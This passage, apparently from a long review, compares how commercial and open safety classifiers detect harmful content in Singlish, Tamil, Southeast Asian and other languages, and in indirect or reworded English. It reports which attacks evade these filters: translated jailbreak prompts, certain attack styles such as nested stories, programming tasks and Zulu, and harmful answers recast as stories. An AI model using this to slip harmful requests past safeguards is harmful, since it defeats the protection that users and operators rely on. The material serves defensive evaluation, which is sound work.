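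A smaller test by Tan and colleagues avoids this problem by using 391 cases that native speakers wrote directly in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The cases include harmful text and harmless text that a filter might mistake for harmful. Of the 108 Tamil cases, 72 were harmful, so a filter that never flagged anything would have been right on 33.3% of them. OpenAI's service was right on 36.1%, and Amazon's on 35.2%. Poor translation therefore cannot be the main reason they flag almost nothing in Tamil. In Chinese, Amazon's filter was right on 22.2% of cases, compared with 16.2% for a filter that flagged nothing.

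The native speakers' cases also give some reason to doubt the better Tamil results. Microsoft's filter was right on 66.7% of them, the same as if it had flagged everything, and Model Armor was right on 62.0%.

OpenAI's low Tamil score may be partly due to the 0.5 cut-off, in which case a lower one would help. Neither GovTech paper reports AUPRC, which measures performance across all cut-offs, so a developer would have to collect labelled Tamil text to test this.

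*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test set in seven Southeast Asian languages, points out that *RabakBench*'s prompts come from online forums and mainly reflect conversation between people, not messages to an LLM. Turning comments into questions only partly addresses this. Lin and colleagues found in *ToxicChat* that results on social media text may poorly predict performance on chatbot traffic, so the *RabakBench* scores are more reliable for a company moderating a forum than for one protecting a chatbot.

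### What counts as harmful in Singapore

Some of the missed items reflect a difference in policy. RabakBench's mildest sexual category, "not appropriate for minors", includes a suggestion to talk about how condoms work, whereas OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy explicitly exempts sex education. RabakBench's labelling instructions also count swearing in a complaint about a long queue as misconduct. A service that allows such remarks may be following its own rules.

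The companies' categories differ in larger ways too. Chua and colleagues matched each provider's categories to their own six, but some of the six had no counterpart. Perspective has none for sexual content, self-harm or crime, and Model Armor has none for violence or self-harm. Microsoft's filter has four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), so the team counted its violence flags towards illegal activity as well. Its F1 for illegal activity in Singlish was 1.6. Misconduct is the largest category in RabakBench, so these gaps hurt the filters' scores.

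However, having a category for a type of harm did not guarantee that a service detected it well. OpenAI's service has categories for advice on wrongdoing, but its F1 score for illegal activity in Singlish was only 14.1. Amazon's service has a misconduct category and scored 28.5. Both did better on other harms. OpenAI's service scored 64.8 for thoughts of self-harm, and Amazon's scored 71.2 for hate, the highest of any system in that category.

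Chua and colleagues attribute many errors to the filters' failure to recognise local exaggeration. Their example is a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the tracks of the MRT, Singapore's metro. They report that human annotators understood it as ordinary frustration, while most filters flagged it as serious self-harm. Errors like this would send harmless complaints for review and might push people towards standard English.

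The example also exposes an inconsistency in the labels. Chua and colleagues gave their three labelling LLMs instructions that include a nearly identical sentence, about failing exams, as an example of self-harm ideation. A similar item in the test set could therefore be labelled "unsafe", and a filter that flagged it would be scored as correct for making the mistake they criticise. The sentence might be a joke from one student and a warning sign from another, and a counselling service would probably want to see both.

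### LionGuard 2, a classifier trained on local text

GovTech has proposed its own remedy, LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore. Tan and colleagues offer it as evidence that local training data can matter more than model size. The LionGuard 2 and RabakBench papers have the same four authors and use the same harm categories and the same three labelling LLMs. LionGuard 2's results on RabakBench are therefore not an independent comparison with the commercial services.

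LionGuard 2 sends a text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a model that converts it into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A small network then turns these numbers into scores for the six categories and one overall score for "unsafe". For categories with two severity levels, the network gives a probability for each level, and the probability of the more severe level cannot exceed that of the milder one. The network has 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes. GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor because the embedding model stays unchanged.

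LionGuard 2's training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. Another 2,098 are comments rewritten as chatbot queries, and the rest come from public English datasets. None of the texts are translations, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear only where Singlish writers mixed them in. LionGuard 2 still scored 88.1 in Singlish, 87.8 in Chinese, 78.4 in Malay and 66.6 in Tamil on RabakBench, which is further evidence of transfer between languages. The choice of embedding model made a large difference. Tan and colleagues tried five others with the same design, and the Tamil score with one of them was 3.8.

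The training experiments are the most useful part of the paper for other countries. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3 when trained only on the Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5 when trained on both. A version trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil items, but adding machine translations of the same data into Malay and Tamil lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini, which did the translation, either softened the abuse or misunderstood the context. Chua and colleagues used the same model to translate RabakBench, though they guided it with examples from professional translators.

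LionGuard 2 was also less affected by typing errors than OpenAI's service. When the team added random misspellings, punctuation and case changes to the Singlish items, LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's fell from 64.0 to 52.2.

The headline scores are less impressive when compared with the 86.7 that a filter would get by flagging everything. LionGuard 2 beats that baseline by 1.4 points in Singlish and 1.1 in Chinese, and falls below it in Malay and Tamil. SGHateCheck, a Singaporean hate-speech test that mixes hateful sentences with harmless ones, provides better evidence. LionGuard 2 scored 98.8 on it in Singlish, so it can have missed few hateful sentences and flagged few harmless ones. OpenAI's service scored 89.6 and Amazon's 82.2. One of LionGuard 2's authors also worked on SGHateCheck, but the test predates the classifier.

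On the 391 cases written by native speakers, LionGuard 2 was most accurate in Chinese (85.5%) and Malay (79.5%), but its accuracy in Tamil was only 40.7%. Microsoft's filter was more accurate overall, at 72.6% to LionGuard 2's 70.6%. Flagging every case would have been more accurate than either, because 79% of the cases were harmful. Tan and colleagues also report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmful and harmless cases in proportion to their numbers. Flagging everything would score 69.8 on that measure, slightly below LionGuard 2's 72.7 and Microsoft's 74.2.

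LionGuard 2's results are mixed outside the Singaporean content it was built for. On the public test set from OpenAI's 2022 paper, it scored 70.5, compared with 77.1 for OpenAI's service and 82.2 for Llama Guard 3. It also depends on OpenAI's embedding model, and any change to that model could require GovTech to retrain and retest the classifier.

GovTech uses LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, the Singapore government's platform for AI safety tools, and has released the model's weights. Thian reports in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that government LLM systems can call it as a service. The design suits a state agency with plenty of local forum text and people who can judge it. A developer serving Tamil speakers would benefit less from copying it, because Tan and colleagues found that every embedding model they tried did poorly in Tamil. They plan to look for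 better Tamil translations and other ways of splitting Tamil words.

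## Translated prompts, plain and with jailbreak wording

The weak scores in Tamil came from one country's test set and might be specific to it. In two 2025 experiments, researchers translated harmful prompts into a wider range of languages. In the first, three commercial services' F1 scores fell by 2 to 36 points, depending on the service and the test set. The second also added jailbreak wording. OpenAI's service caught 60% of plain harmful prompts in English, but only 22% of jailbreak prompts across English and nine other languages. Most of that drop came from the change in languages rather than the jailbreak wording.

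### Three commercial services on four test sets

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a guard model for 17 languages, eleven of them European. They trained it on 1.91 million exchanges between users and LLMs. About 1.47 million were machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations in many languages. They also made a test set of 29,000 items by having GPT-4o translate part of WildGuardMix, list the likely errors in its translation and then revise it.

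Kumar and colleagues ran only guard models on that test set. They tested the commercial services on four older test sets, each with an English version and versions in other languages. RTP-LX contains toxic and harmless text that people translated or adapted by hand. OpenAI's public moderation test set is in English, so Kumar and colleagues put it through Google Translate. XSafety has about 2,800 prompts, which its makers translated by machine and then checked. MultiJail is the set of 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate.

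The services were Perspective, OpenAI's current moderation model and Google's text moderation, which is part of Cloud Natural Language and separate from Model Armor. The table gives F1 in English, then F1 in the other languages combined.

| Test set | Perspective | OpenAI | Google text moderation | PolyGuard (7-billion-parameter version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 97.1 → 82.0 | 87.5 → 74.1 | 90.4 → 83.2 | 91.3 → 83.2 |
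| OpenAI's test set | 69.4 → 64.2 | 74.4 → 68.1 | 59.6 → 53.9 | 74.4 → 69.5 |
| XSafety | 27.6 → 6.6 | 58.0 → 22.5 | 50.4 → 41.8 | 72.1 → 35.3 |
| MultiJail | 53.8 → 45.4 | 82.6 → 66.9 | 83.1 → 80.9 | 93.9 → 86.4 |

All three services did worse outside English on every test set, but the drop varied widely. OpenAI's service lost 6 points on its own test set and 36 on XSafety. On MultiJail, it lost 16 points, while Google's lost 2. OpenAI's XSafety scores correspond to a recall of about 41% in English and 13% in the other languages if every flag was correct, or slightly higher if some were false alarms.

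English results would also have misled a customer choosing between OpenAI's and Google's services. On XSafety, OpenAI's service scored 8 points higher than Google's in English but little more than half as high in the other languages.

Google's results may be steady across languages partly because its service flags too much. XSafety and MultiJail consist mostly of prompts meant to draw harmful answers from an LLM, so over-flagging barely lowers F1 on them. In a separate test of recall, Google's service caught 95% of a collection of toxic English texts and 87% of a Ukrainian collection, compared with 54% and 42% for OpenAI's. But on OpenAI's test set, which includes harmless text, Google's service had the lowest F1 of the three, both in English and in translation. High recall with a low F1 usually means many false alarms. Kumar and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so it is unclear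 how far Google's service recognises harm across languages and how far it just flags more of everything.

They also tested code-mixed prompts, which switch between languages. On one set, F1 for OpenAI's service fell from 82.8 in English to 74.2 on mixed text. The English scores nearly match those on MultiJail, so the underlying prompts are probably the same, and mixing languages lowered F1 about half as much as full translation did. On a second dataset, OpenAI's service again scored highest in English (73.3), followed by mixed text (68.1) and translations (63.8). The English words left in a mixed prompt presumably help. Google's service lost less than 2 points in each case.

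Kumar and colleagues were promoting their own classifier, PolyGuard, and some of their choices favoured it. GPT-4o labelled much of PolyGuard's training data and also supplied the labels for XSafety and MultiJail, so on those two benchmarks PolyGuard was scored against labels from a model that had helped train it. But they also reported that Perspective beat PolyGuard on English RTP-LX and that Google's service beat it on XSafety outside English. The gap between OpenAI's service and Google's is more credible than PolyGuard's lead over both, because the researchers had no obvious stake in which of those two did better.

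### How much of the gap comes from the test data

The XSafety results look suspicious because ten of the eleven systems compared, including PolyGuard, lost roughly half or more of their English score. Google's service was the only exception. Several systems lost only a few points on MultiJail, even though it includes Javanese and Swahili, while XSafety includes Chinese and French. Harder languages are therefore unlikely to explain the larger drops on XSafety.

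The labels are one possible cause. XSafety and MultiJail were designed to test LLMs, and some of their prompts are harmless, so Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which ones a classifier should flag. They did this twice, using instructions from two different guard models, and the results hardly changed. With the second set of labels, OpenAI's service still fell from 60.1 to 23.5 on XSafety. The drop therefore isn't due to one particular set of instructions, but both sets of labels reflect GPT-4o's judgement. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-4o judged each translation or only the English original. If it judged each translation, its weaknesses in other languages could have affected the labels there.

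The original labels can be worse. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025), a position paper, examined five classifiers, including OpenAI's, on four datasets covering 18 languages. It points out that MultiJail's supposedly harmful prompts include "Who are the people getting married?" and a question about the duties of a good wife. A classifier is right to let these through, but a test scored against the labels counts each one as a miss.

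Such labeling mistakes lower scores without necessarily creating a gap between languages. A harmless question with the wrong label has that label in both English and Swahili, so a classifier that judges it correctly loses the same point in both. The same applies when annotators reasonably disagree about a label. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 items per language from their own data. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, though the values they list for individual languages average only about 0.41. Many of these items are evidently open to argument. But the annotators agreed about as well on the translations as on the English originals, so their disagreement can't explain why a classifier does worse on the translations.

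Vajjala also found that classifications differed between languages where the correct label was beyond dispute. One version of IBM's guard model Granite Guardian flagged a question about burning down an orphanage when it was in English, but classified it as safe in Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese.

Bad translation, unlike bad labelling, affects only one side of the comparison, and it is common enough to matter. When GPT-4o reviewed prompts translated by NLLB, an open translation model, it rated 23% of the Chinese versions as bad but only 4% of the Hindi ones. A test built from these translations would make a classifier look worse in Chinese than in Hindi even if it handled both languages equally well. Kumar and colleagues used a better model for Chinese, but GPT-4o still rated 9% of that model's translations as bad.

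Their human check was more reassuring. The majority verdict on whether a translation was harmful almost always matched the verdict on its English original, with an average alpha of 0.94 and a low of 0.76 in Japanese. That agreement probably overstates the accuracy of the translations, because the same people judged the original and the translation side by side. The check also covered PolyGuard's own data, not the four sets used to test the commercial services.

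Google's and OpenAI's services classified the same MultiJail translations and were scored against the same labels, but Google's lost 2 points while OpenAI's lost 16. Unless Google's service was flagging prompts almost regardless of their content, the translations kept enough of the harmful meaning for a classifier to detect it.

Text originally written in each language avoids translation errors, but it makes languages hard to compare because the texts differ. In Kumar and colleagues' recall test, OpenAI's service caught 99.8% of toxic Portuguese texts and 54.2% of toxic English ones, in two collections from the same publisher. The service is unlikely to understand Portuguese better than English, and the Portuguese texts were probably blunter. Vajjala ran into the same difficulty. The Granite Guardian models had their best average on Aya Red-teaming, the only one of the four datasets whose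 prompts were written separately for each language. Native writing may be easier to classify than translated text, or that dataset may contain more obvious prompts.

Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*. They found that 8 use only native writing, 2 only translations from English, 2 only synthetic text and 25 a mixture of these. They criticise benchmarks for relying heavily on translated prompts and for reporting one score for many languages. PolyGuard's comparison of commercial classifiers does both, and its combined score for "other languages" could hide a sharp drop in performance like the one OpenAI's service had in Tamil on RabakBench.

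Classifiers also score higher on translated test sets when they were trained on similar translations. A version of PolyGuard trained only on real conversations scored 64.7 on the developers' own translated test set, while one trained only on translations scored 85.0. Both scored 74.6 on the four older test sets. The 20-point advantage came from training and test data that shared a source.

Vajjala tested the two Granite Guardian models on both harmful and harmless RTP-LX prompts. Both models flagged too many harmless prompts, and the gap between their accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts was larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi. A model can therefore appear to keep its recall in a smaller language by flagging more prompts of every kind. Vajjala concludes that all five classifiers flag too much, but reports this test for only the two Granite models.

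Faulty data can explain low scores in general and perhaps some of the collapse on XSafety. It explains much less of the gap on MultiJail, where native speakers translated the prompts and another service handled them without much loss.

### Jailbreak wording in ten languages

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) tested translated prompts with and without jailbreak wording. They started with 8,959 harmful English prompts from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, and 18,846 harmless instructions from another dataset. They also rewrote 1,799 harmful requests from four other datasets using nine attack styles, including role-play, nested stories and programming tasks. They then used Google Translate to translate everything into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. They kept 90% of the full set, more than 266,000 prompts, for testing.

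On plain harmful prompts in English, recall was 59.7% for OpenAI's service and 58.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. On jailbreak prompts in all ten languages, recall was 21.9% for OpenAI's service and 41.0% for Llama Guard. Shan and Yang present these as drops of 38 and 18 points under "multilingual jailbreak prompts". The comparison changes both the languages and the wording, so it can't show which caused the drops.

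Even the starting figures are low compared with Xin and colleagues' test, where OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both flagged a much larger share of the plain harmful prompts. The labels may again be responsible. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, explains that BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair. A harmless question with a harmful answer could therefore have entered Shan and Yang's test as a harmful prompt.

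A classifier can have steady recall across languages and attack styles and still do no better than chance, as results for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 show. It caught about 45% of the harmful prompts whether they were in plain English, in plain wording in the other languages, or written as jailbreaks. But only 36% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, the same as the share of harmful prompts in the whole test set. It must therefore have flagged about 45% of the harmless prompts too.

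The larger Llama Guard and OpenAI's service were far more precise, at 91% and 96%. These figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and OpenAI's service under 1%. OpenAI's service evidently flags less readily at its default threshold, and a lower threshold might catch some of the prompts it missed. Shan and Yang used the service's yes-or-no flag and did not test other thresholds.

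Their own guard model, SEALGuard, reached a recall of 97% and a precision of 99%. They made it by fine-tuning a language model for Southeast Asian languages on 5% of the same dataset, with the same nine attack styles. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from others, so the model could have succeeded partly by recognising where a prompt came from. The language model had a recall of only 15% before fine-tuning, and a version about a fifth of its size did almost as well as SEALGuard once it was fine-tuned too. This suggests that the test was easy for any model trained on some of the data.

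### Separating translation from attack style

A fair comparison would use four versions of each harmful request: plain English, a plain translation, English with jailbreak wording, and a translation of the jailbreak version. The same classifier would check all four at the same threshold. Harmless requests in the same four versions would show whether the classifier was reacting to the harm or only to the foreign language or jailbreak wording.

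This design answers three questions. The difference between the two plain versions is the cost of translation for an ordinary user. The difference between the two English versions is the cost of the attack style. The third question is whether each makes the other worse:

(plain English − plain translated) − (jailbreak English − jailbreak translated)

If the result is zero, the drops in detection from translation and jailbreak wording add up. If it is negative, translation lowers detection more for jailbreak prompts than for plain ones, so an attacker gains extra by combining translation with jailbreak wording.

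Shan and Yang's other results cover some combinations of language and attack style. The table gives recall in percent, first for OpenAI's service and then for the larger Llama Guard 3. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Language | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 59.7 / 58.8 | not reported |
| Nine other languages | 29.4 / 49.6 | between 13 and 24* / between 34 and 46* |
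| All ten together | 32.4* / 50.5* | 21.9 / 41.0 |

The bottom row lets us compare plain and jailbreak prompts with the same mix of languages. OpenAI's service drops 27 points from plain English prompts to plain prompts in all ten languages, and another 11 from there to jailbreak prompts. Language therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the published drop. Llama Guard drops about 8 and 10 points in the same two steps, so wording matters slightly more than language for that classifier.

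The paper doesn't report separate recall figures for English and translated jailbreak prompts, but only a tenth of the jailbreak prompts were in English, so the pooled figure limits how high or low recall on the translated ones could be. Pooled recall is (E + 9T) / 10, where E is recall on English jailbreak prompts and T is recall on translated ones. For OpenAI's service, pooled recall is 21.9%, so T must be between 13.2% (if E were 100%) and 24.3% (if E were 0%). OpenAI's service therefore missed at least three-quarters of the translated jailbreak prompts, regardless of its recall on the English ones.

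The best remedy depends on the service's recall on English jailbreak prompts, which could be almost anything. If it caught 60% of them, the same share as for plain ones, its recall on the translated jailbreak prompts would be about 18%. The attack styles would then be a problem only outside English, and the obvious response would be better training data in other languages. If it caught only 22% in English, its recall on the translated prompts would also be 22%. Translation would then give no further advantage to an attacker who already used jailbreak wording, and OpenAI would do better to start with attacks in English.

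Deng and colleagues' results on LLM refusals came closer to the second case, but classifiers may behave differently.

A third difference, which would remain even in a complete grid, is that the plain prompts came from BeaverTails and the jailbreak prompts from four other datasets. Shan and Yang chose these partly to avoid testing on data that the classifiers had already seen. The 11-point drop attributed to jailbreak wording therefore also includes the effect of any difference between the underlying requests. The drop from translation doesn't have this problem, because the plain prompts in every language are versions of the same originals.

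The attack styles also blur the language categories. One of the nine relies on Zulu, so not all of the "English" jailbreak prompts are in English. Another uses a cipher, and it is unclear how Google Translate handled the encoded text. Shan and Yang don't report testing whether the translated attacks still worked on an LLM, so some of the prompts that the classifiers let through may have been too garbled to do harm.

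Some attack styles are also much harder to detect than others. Llama Guard caught fewer than 30% of prompts in four of the nine styles: nested stories, two kinds of programming task, and the one that relies on Zulu. Its average was 41%, so it must have done much better on some of the others.

### Later tests that vary both

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on jailbreak prompts in English and ten other languages, including Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili. They translated 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 harmless ones with Google Translate and checked the results by hand, for a total of 660 items. OpenAI's service caught 28.5% of the jailbreak prompts (about 94 of 330) with 95% precision (about 5 false alarms). By the same arithmetic as before, its recall outside English was between 21% and 31%.

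The figure is close to Shan and Yang's, even though it comes from different prompts and mostly different languages. But all 330 items derive from 30 original prompts, and a classifier that misses a prompt in Tamil will often miss it in Telugu too. With so few independent cases, the estimate could be off by up to 16 points either way.

General-purpose LLMs did much better on the same items. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each prompt was safe or unsafe, and it caught 99.7% of the jailbreak prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them. The translations must therefore have kept enough meaning for a capable model to recognise the intent, so poor translation can't be the main reason OpenAI's service missed so many. But the LLMs also flagged more harmless prompts, roughly 9% for GPT-5 and 17% for Claude, and they cost more to run on every message than a small classifier.

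The experiment covers only half of the four-way comparison because it contains no plain harmful prompts. It does offer some evidence on the missing English figure. Jiang and colleagues report that most detectors other than the directly prompted GPT and Claude models did well in English and much worse in the low-resource languages, with the smallest drop in Javanese. Against those detectors, translation evidently still helped attackers who were already using jailbreak wording.

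The service's recall may be low partly because it is built to detect harmful content, and a jailbreak prompt can consist mainly of instructions to ignore rules, with little that breaks a content policy. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model built to detect attacks, caught 52.7% of Jiang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts at about the same precision as OpenAI's service. On Kasundra and colleagues' English benchmarks, it caught 77% of attacks but only 2% of ordinary harmful content. A developer who wants to detect both would need two classifiers, or one trained for both tasks.

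Jiang and colleagues built their own detector, which had a recall of 97.3%. They trained it on other prompts from the same English dataset, translated into the ten test languages, and kept only translations that preserved the meaning and, for jailbreak prompts, still worked. This filtering may matter, because machine-translated training data had made GovTech's classifier worse in Tamil, but here it raised a standard small model's recall from 47% to 97%. When Jiang and colleagues left one language at a time out of the training data, their detector still averaged an F1 of 97.1 in the missing language. Its worst result was in Burmese, where it caught 25 of the 30 jailbreak prompts. These results are good evidence that detection of familiar attacks can transfer to a new language, but they are little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

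Kasundra and colleagues come closest to testing every combination of language and attack style, though only for their own model, AprielGuard. It classifies each input separately as harmful or not and as an attack or not, so a harmless question with jailbreak wording can get a different result from a plain request for help with a crime. The team assembled about 45,000 items to test the harm classification and 18,000 to test the attack classification, then used a model to translate both sets into eight other language varieties.

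In English, AprielGuard had an F1 of 0.88 for harmful content and 0.93 for attacks, with a false-positive rate of 11% for each. Kasundra and colleagues report that both scores stayed close to these levels in translation, with a slight drop in Japanese. If so, there is no sign that translation hurt the detection of attacks more than the detection of harmful content.

The AprielGuard paper tested no other guard model or commercial service on the translated sets, so we can't tell whether AprielGuard is unusually robust or the translations were easy. The attack prompts came largely from public collections, and results on those may not hold for unseen attacks. The test also covered relatively easy languages: French, Canadian French, German, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese. All but Japanese are European languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training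 text, and AprielGuard did worse on Japanese.

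## Commercial moderation services on indirect and reworded English

Commercial moderation services can miss hostile text in plain English if it contains no slurs or threats. They also flag harmless text that mentions minorities. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) measured both errors in five services. Other researchers have reworded texts without changing their meaning to see whether a classifier's verdict changes, but they tested guard models, not commercial services.

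### An audit of five services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation endpoint and Perspective. The Amazon and Microsoft products differ from the ones GovTech tested in Singapore. The results for OpenAI come from the predecessor of its current model.

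The team used four English datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Two focus on implicit hate speech, which demeans a group through stereotypes, sarcasm or coded terms instead of slurs. Of these, ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements, while the statements in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) were written by people. The hate speech in the other two datasets is mostly explicit. HateXplain contains short posts, and Civil Comments contains longer comments.

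The table gives the percentage of hateful items each service missed, then the percentage of harmless items it flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 20 / 44 | 8 / 8 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 2 / 58 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 10 / 61 | 28 / 20 |
| OpenAI | 54* / 6 | 53 / 9 | 9 / 41 | 26 / 17 |
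| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 42 | 21 / 3 |

The figure with an asterisk is calculated from OpenAI's published accuracy of 70.3%. The paper lists a miss rate of 33.2%, which doesn't fit that accuracy.

All five services missed a larger share of hateful items in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. Indirect wording probably explains some of the misses, but the datasets also differ in length, origin and labelling. On HateXplain, each service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may partly reflect familiarity with the data, because Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, also published that dataset.

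Some of the misses were due to the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues report ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On ToxiGen, Perspective had an ROC AUC of 0.83 and OpenAI's service 0.87. Both ranked the items fairly well, so lower thresholds would have caught many more of the hateful ones, though with some false alarms. Google's service had an ROC AUC of 0.52 on HateXplain, so no threshold would have made it useful there.

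Average error rates also hid large differences between target groups. ToxiGen included 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. A forum that automatically deleted flagged posts would have removed almost all discussion of Jewish people.

### How reliance on certain words causes both errors

In an invented example, a classifier flags every sentence that names a minority group. Of 100 hateful sentences, 80 name the group and 20 only allude to it. Of 100 harmless sentences, 30 name the group. The classifier therefore misses 20 hateful sentences and wrongly flags 30 harmless ones. If its developer gives the group's name less weight, it flags fewer harmless sentences but misses more hateful ones. It can reduce both kinds of error only by using the rest of the sentence.

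A classifier can easily learn this shortcut from its training data. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences containing neutral terms for minorities, such as "Muslim" or "gay", and found that 85% were labeled "hateful". The share was 97% for terms referring to Muslims and Islam. A classifier trained on such data could score well by treating the word itself as evidence of hate.

To test whether the services had this weakness, the team swapped identity terms and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. For instance, they compared "Being gay is great" with "Being straight is great". They used 34 pairs of terms in about 35,000 pairs of sentences and calculated the difference

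D = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

A negative D means the service scored the minority version as more hateful. The mean D was −0.24 for "gay", which is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold, but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service was the least biased overall.

The services did not treat every minority term as a sign of hate. For the sentence "Being Asian is fun", the average score across services was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the version with "White". Terms for Latino people also tended to score lower than their majority counterparts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the services' training data contained too little hate speech against these groups, which would also help explain why the services often missed it.

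The team then estimated how much each word contributed to a score by masking different combinations of words and measuring the change. Identity terms often raised the scores of sentences that the services wrongly flagged. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" often lowered the scores of hateful sentences that the services missed, so a demeaning statement in cheerful language could pass.

The word analysis covered only sentences that the services had misclassified, so it doesn't show how much the services rely on these words when they classify correctly. OpenAI's and Perspective's rankings on ToxiGen suggest that both use more than a list of words, since many of ToxiGen's hateful statements contain neither slurs nor identity terms. The swap test is better evidence that the services rely on particular words, because it wasn't limited to misclassified sentences. It shows a strong effect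 for a few terms and a small one for many others.

### Counter-speech and reclaimed terms

Counter-speech challenges hateful statements, often by quoting them. Reclaimed terms are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, sometimes with pride. Both can contain the same words as hate speech, so a classifier has to account for who is speaking and why.

Two of the researchers assigned a cause to each of 928 wrongly flagged items and 1,086 missed ones. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed terms accounted for 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Neutral mentions of a group caused more false alarms for most services, including 27% of Microsoft's. Among the missed items, 19% to 28% were implicit hate speech, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an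 unfamiliar name.

These percentages are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed terms. A category can make up a small share of the errors because it is rare in the data. The errors were also hard to classify. The two researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful, and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. They used the word contributions to decide why a service had failed, so their classification doesn't independently confirm that the services rely on particular words.

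*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested reclaimed terms more directly, after Google had announced the end of Perspective (cited in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Platforms are turning to LLMs that apply a written policy to each message. The paper compared four general-purpose LLMs and four systems designed for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline, on reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs, labelled by members of the communities concerned. No system reliably agreed with the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. It made little difference whether a system was built for moderation.

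Hartmann and colleagues recommend research on giving classifiers more context, such as who is speaking, to whom and on what kind of forum, but this may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 general and safety-specific models that assess whether text is safe. The models could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing tendencies. So telling such a model that the speaker belongs to the group a slur targets could have little effect.

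### The same answer as a list, a news report or a story

The audit compared different texts, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. *HateBench* (2025), which studied detectors including Perspective and OpenAI's service, has the same limitation. It found that hate-speech detectors struggled with text from newer LLMs, which use a wider vocabulary but may also write different kinds of hateful text.

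In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) kept the content fixed while testing four open safety judges, which are classifiers researchers use to decide whether an LLM's answer is harmful. Three are guard models (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and the fourth came with HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on LLMs.

The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from a public dataset and had an LLM rewrite each as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. They collected new human labels for the rewritten answers without showing the original ones. The new labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of answers in each style, so the rewriting hardly changed which answers people considered harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers each judge missed.

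| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The story format made three of the judges miss more harmful answers. HarmBench's judge missed 18 of 50 instead of 6. A researcher using it to measure jailbreaks would have counted fewer successes only because the LLM answered in story form. But each answer is worth two percentage points, so WildGuard's increase represents only five answers.

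The same three judges also flagged fewer harmless stories, so their miss rates rose partly because they flagged stories less often in general. A lower threshold for stories might catch some of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 did the opposite, flagging 18% of harmless stories compared with 12% of the original answers. Unlike the role-play or professional framing that attackers use, these rewrites were not meant to disguise a request.

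### Measuring how often a verdict flips

A safety classifier should score two harmless refusals from an LLM alike, even if they are worded differently. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports that a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would block the second refusal, possibly because it contains the word "unsafe".

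They measure this problem with a flip rate:
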